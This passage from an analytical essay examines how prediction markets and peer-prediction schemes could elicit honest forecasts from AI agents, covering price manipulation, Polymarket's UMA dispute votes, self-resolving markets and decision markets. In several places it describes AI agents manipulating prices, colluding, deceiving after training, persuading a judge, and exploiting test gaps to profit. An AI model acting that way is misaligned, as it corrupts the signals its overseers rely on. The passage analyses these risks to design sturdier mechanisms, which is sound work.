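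Agents could instead learn to distort the opening price. If the operator opens the market at the average of the agents' stated probabilities, agents who all honestly say 0.90 have nothing left to earn by trading. If they all say 0.50 instead, they can earn the 36.8 by trading the price up to 0.90. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI agents would learn to do this. The operator can reduce the incentive by also paying agents for the accuracy of their first statements, using a proper scoring rule.

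### A trader who can afford to lose

Logical inductors and markets of Kelly bettors both rely on losses to end a bad trader's influence. But a manipulator who benefits elsewhere from a distorted price can accept those losses and bring in more money.

A rich manipulator can also keep pushing the price until the traders correcting it run out of money before the contract settles. Suppose ten honest agents hold 10 units each and all know that the right probability is 0.60. With b = 100, each push from 0.60 to 0.90 costs the manipulator 138.6, and each full correction costs the honest agents 40.5. They can fully correct two pushes, but after the third they have 18.9 left, which brings the price down only to 0.74. A fourth push returns it to 0.90, and the honest agents have no money left to correct it.

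The manipulator needs about 510 units for this and expects to lose about 120 of them. That loss is worth taking if the price will influence a decision worth thousands. The honest agents expect a large profit when the contract settles, but they won't have that money in time to correct the price.

Manipulation can be much cheaper when everyone knows which trade will be the last, because a manipulator who makes that trade has to move the price only once, and nobody can trade afterward to correct it. An operator can make this harder by closing the market at a random moment or by using the average price over several rounds.

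The operator of a closed AI market has an advantage over Polymarket and Kalshi, because agents can trade only with money the operator created. This makes the agents more like the traders the theory assumes, provided the operator controls how much each can spend on a single question. Without that control, a hostile agent that keeps its winnings would become more dangerous as its record improved, because it could forecast honestly on a hundred unimportant questions and then spend everything it had earned on distorting the price of the one that mattered.

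A spending limit for each question prevents this, but it must cover the combined spending of agents that act together. Like any small budget, the limit can also leave the only agent that knows the answer short of money.

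## How to pay traders when the answer may never be known

A trader who corrects a distorted price makes money only if someone later establishes what happened and pays out the contracts to match. For many questions, nobody ever establishes the answer, and for others, the people who decide it have bet on the result.

### Sentences that nobody can prove or disprove

This problem arises for logical inductors because the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove some sentences. Traders can still profit from inconsistent prices on these sentences, because the market values their holdings in every world that the theorems proved so far allow. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to a fully consistent set of probabilities, even for undecidable sentences.

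Little else constrains the price of an undecidable sentence. A trader who buys one share of it at 0.30 every day for 100 days gains $70 in worlds where the sentence is true and loses $30 in worlds where it is false. Both kinds of world remain possible, and the possible loss grows with the possible gain, so the trader isn't exploiting the market. The theory also keeps the price away from 0 and 1, but it gives no basis for choosing between 0.30 and 0.60.

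Consistency helps even less with questions in ordinary language. No proof checker can list which claims conflict, so traders may disagree about whether two prices are inconsistent. Opposite beliefs can also be equally consistent. For example, traders could consistently price "the policy reduced crime" at 0.90 and "the policy didn't reduce crime" at 0.10, or the reverse.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people predicted the gender of blog authors. Their answers never contradicted one another, but only 60% were right on the test questions. The paper's method, which looks for answers that fit together, did no better than chance at a task where the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that such methods may sort statements by a feature more prominent to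 the model than truth.

### When token holders decide

Polymarket settles its contracts through UMA, a blockchain protocol. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, which Cryptonewz (2025) gives as $750. If nobody objects during a challenge period, the proposal stands. After an objection, UMA's token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputes among 140,582 events up to October 2025, or 0.4%. Trading on the disputed events totaled $972 million.

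In one contract, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. The Defiant reported that "yes" was trading at 12 cents after the disclosure. The token holders then settled the contract as "no", with 98.6% of the voting power in favor, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

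The 12 cents reflected how traders expected the token holders to rule, not the probability of a sale, since everyone could read that the sale had happened. The token holders weren't necessarily biased, as they may have thought that only information available by the deadline should count, but a trader who had correctly forecast the sale still lost.

A dispute in March 2025 raised more serious doubts about the voters. A Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April rose from 9% to 100% within about a day and settled as "yes", although the two sides had announced no agreement. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person cast about 25% of the votes from three wallets. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against users' expectations but refused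 refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Anyone who bought at 9 cents multiplied their money by 11. Most arguments that manipulation fails assume the manipulator loses money at settlement. A manipulator who can influence the settlement profits instead, at the expense of the traders who tried to correct the price.

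Barron's (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen Polymarket contracts that went to a vote. In 36 of them, some voters had bets on the contract, and they always voted for the side they had bet on. They may still have voted honestly, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" would both buy "no" and vote for it. *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports a larger count, in which nearly one in five disputes had voters with a financial stake. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote.

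Better wording would prevent some disputes, but it's unclear how many. When Wen and colleagues showed AI models the rules of disputed and undisputed contracts, the best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from confusing events and conflicting reports, but the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity. Some contracts also have no option that matches what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship that allowed only one winner, but two players won.

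Replacing the voters with an AI judge would remove the voters' bets, but agents would still forecast the judge's ruling rather than the event. If agents could send the judge messages, they would also have a reason to persuade it.

### Paying for a judge's belief or for agreement

Hubinger's market-making proposal pays the predictor for matching what a person believes after reading the arguments. The person doesn't need to know the answer in advance but has to recognise the right argument when it appears. Each settlement also takes a person's time.

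Paying agents to agree with one another is cheaper. The simplest version pays an agent when its answer matches another agent's. An agent with unusual evidence then earns more by ignoring it and giving the answer it expects the other agent to give.

Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding an agent whose answer helps predict another agent's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of agent B's answer before and after it sees agent A's. Agent A's score is

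ln Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − ln Pr(B's answer)

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and each agent is independently right 80% of the time. Two honest agents then agree 68% of the time, so seeing A's answer raises the expert's probability that B will give the same answer from 0.50 to 0.68. Agent A scores 0.31 when they agree and −0.45 when they don't. It averages 0.07 if it answers honestly and −0.21 if it always gives the opposite of its honest answer. If every agent says "yes" to everything, the expert learns nothing from any answer and everyone scores zero.

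The theorem behind the method assumes that all agents and experts start from the same probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more on average. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for agents that start from different probabilities, provided the groups of agents and experts are large and come from the same population.

In the main training experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was first trained to deceive. Peer prediction, with an expert about 60 times smaller, was then used to choose better and worse answers for further training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The result is promising for catching a lone deceiver, but three of the four agents that supplied answers had no instruction to deceive, and the theorems don't cover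 agents that collude. "Honest" here means that an agent reports what it believes, even if it is wrong.

### A market settled by a later trader

An operator could also pay contracts at the market's closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, because the contracts have no value beyond what other traders will pay. It describes researchers who settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The prices predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the replication results, so this accuracy is not evidence that the method works.

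Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a more careful version, which runs as follows.

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds its own evidence and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability α, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last k agents receive a flat fee. The market scores everyone before them against the last agent's report, r.

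An agent that moves the forecast from p to q receives

r · ln(q/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the LMSR payment with b = 1, except that a "yes" contract pays r instead of 1 or 0. An agent that moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 earns 0.17 if the last agent says 0.80 and loses 0.26 if the last agent says 0.30.

The gap of k agents exists because an agent might mislead the one whose report determines its pay. Suppose the forecast opens at 0.50, and the first agent's evidence could put the probability at either 0.49 or 0.99. The evidence actually puts it at 0.49, and the second agent has almost no evidence of its own. If the second agent's report determines the payment, the first agent earns roughly nothing by being honest. If it claims 0.99 instead, the second agent reports about 0.99 too, and the first earns 0.64. When several more agents with fresh evidence report in between,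 the lie has less effect on the final report.

The number of agents needed depends on their evidence. For yes-or-no hints that are equally reliable in both directions, the formula in Srinivasan and colleagues gives k = 6, whether the hints are right 60% or 90% of the time. The number rises if two of the hints an agent could have seen differ only slightly. With k = 6, a market with ten agents would score four and pay the other six a flat fee. For the market to average ten reports, α would have to be 10%, but it would then run past ten reports 35% of the time, so the operator would need spare agents.

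Under these rules, it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and believe one another's reports. The proof assumes that agents are rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same probabilities, and always make different forecasts when they have different evidence. Each agent must also have evidence that is useful but far from decisive. The agents' evidence must be independent given the true answer, so that two agents agree only because both have evidence of the truth.

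*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers the design unusually promising but points out that the last trader has enormous power. It also doubts that traders who disagree about fundamentals start from the same probabilities, and sees difficulties in letting anyone trade. The operator of a closed AI market can at least choose the traders. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experimental results and call for tests of their design.

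### Ten agents that share one mistake

Suppose ten copies of a model all give a false claim a 90% chance of being true. Before anyone reports, the first agent discovers the error and can report either 0.90 or 0.10. The table shows its payment under the logarithmic rule with an opening forecast of 0.50. For peer prediction, the agents answer only "yes" or "no", and the table shows the scores from the earlier example against each of the other agents.

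| What settles the payment | Repeat the mistake | Correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | −1.61 | +0.59 |
| A human judge who ends at 0.10 | −1.39 | +0.37 |
| A human judge who ends at 0.90 | +0.37 | −1.39 |
| A last trader who reports 0.90 | +0.37 | −1.39 |
| Peer prediction against a copy that says "yes" | +0.31 | −0.45 |

When someone's final belief determines the payment, the correction pays better only if that belief ends below 0.50. The human judge's belief can fall that far if the agent can show what is wrong. In the self-resolving market, an agent can only report a number, and nine copies that share a misconception have little reason to follow that number. The operator could let agents attach their reasons, but would then be relying on argument as much as on betting.

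If all ten agents sincerely report 0.90, the first earns 0.37 and the others earn nothing because they don't change the forecast. The result is worse if they follow the theory and treat one another's evidence as independent. A belief of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so the last agent would multiply ten such odds and report about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of a false claim.

Peer prediction might still reward an agent that understands a tricky question when the others get it wrong. That agent may also know which mistake the others will make, so its answer could help a well-informed expert predict their answers. But the expert would have to know that the mistake is common, and a small model in that role may not.

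Developers already see the same problem when they train a model by rewarding its most common answer. *TRUER* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question and found that the set often contained a correct answer that a majority vote missed. In those cases, the wrong answer gets the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that consensus can reinforce an initial error because it adds no independent evidence.

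Payment by agreement therefore works when the truth is the main reason agents' answers agree. Using agents with different models, documents and tools brings a group closer to that condition, but the operator still needs some questions with known answers to confirm that the group meets it.

### When the price decides what happens

Some operators want to use prices to choose between actions. Suppose a company runs an LMSR market with b = 100 on whether each of two repair methods, A and B, would work. It will use the method with the higher price and cancel all bets on the other. Method A has a 60% chance of working and B has a 70% chance. B's price is correct at 0.70, but A's is too low at 0.40.

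A trader who knows this earns nothing by correcting A's price to 0.60, because the company still chooses B and cancels the bets on A. But if the trader pushes A's price to 0.71, the company chooses A, the worse method, and the trader expects to make 5.3.

Understating an option can be even easier. If A is priced at 0.60, someone who favours A can push B from 0.70 down to 0.50. The company then chooses A and refunds the bets on B, so the trader loses no money by lying. Nobody finds out how B would have done, and the same mistake can be repeated in the next decision. The bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues face a similar problem, and they eventually test hypotheses that keep predicting higher rewards.

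The known remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the company uses the method with the higher price 95% of the time and the other 5%. When it uses the lower-priced method, it multiplies traders' gains and losses on that method by 20. Each trader's expected payment is then the same as if the company always tried both. A trader now earns 8.1 on average by correcting A's price to 0.60, more than the 5.3 from pushing it to 0.71, and loses 8.2 by understating B.

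For the repairs, using the worse method 5% of the time lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point. But few people would accept a one-in-20 chance of releasing an AI system that the market considers dangerous. The company could lower the chance to one in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply payments by 1,000. The operator's largest possible loss on a market that opens at 0.50 would rise from 69.3 to 69,300, and traders would need enough money to cover losses on the same scale. The company must also be willing to follow the random draw, because traders who expect it to back out have no reason to price the unpopular option honestly.

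Choosing at random also makes the decision independent of circumstances that could otherwise distort the market's predictions. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market on death rates with and without a health programme. The predicted rate might be higher with the programme even if it works, because politicians would adopt it only in a crisis.

None of this is necessary when an engineer can safely try every option. If ten agents each write a fix for the same bug, the engineer can run all ten against the tests and settle every contract.

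### Which AI tasks settle cheaply

Machine-checked proofs come closest to what the theory assumes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine mathematicians submitting such proofs to an official database, which supplies the market with its theorems. Traders can't influence a proof checker's result, and checking a proof usually takes little computation. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

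Software tests are also fast and need few resources, but they can settle bets only on the behavior they check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that models can exploit gaps in the tests. In a market, an agent that knew of such a gap could profit by betting on a faulty fix that passes. The survey also notes that automatic checkers for math sometimes reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar format.

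Forecasts with a fixed date usually settle well, but money moves to the better forecasters only as those dates arrive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested AI agents on prediction-market questions because the outcomes couldn't have been in the training data and didn't depend on any judge. However, Polymarket's token holders do judge some contracts. Questions about a published number, such as a temperature or an election count, are safer than questions about whether a deal or a peace agreement exists.

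For other tasks, finding the right answer is expensive or impossible. Examples include judging whether a research plan is promising, whether a policy caused an improvement, or whether an AI system would behave safely in an untested situation. If an expert could find the answer, an engineer can pay the expert to check a random sample of questions. Suppose a check costs $200 and the engineer checks one question in 20, multiplying the payments to agents on those questions by 20. Checking then costs an average of $10 a question, and agents that don't know which questions will be checked have the same reason to be honest on all of them. This method requires an expert who doesn't make the same mistakes as the agents.

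If nobody can find the answer at any price, an engineer can still average the agents' forecasts, which requires no settlement.
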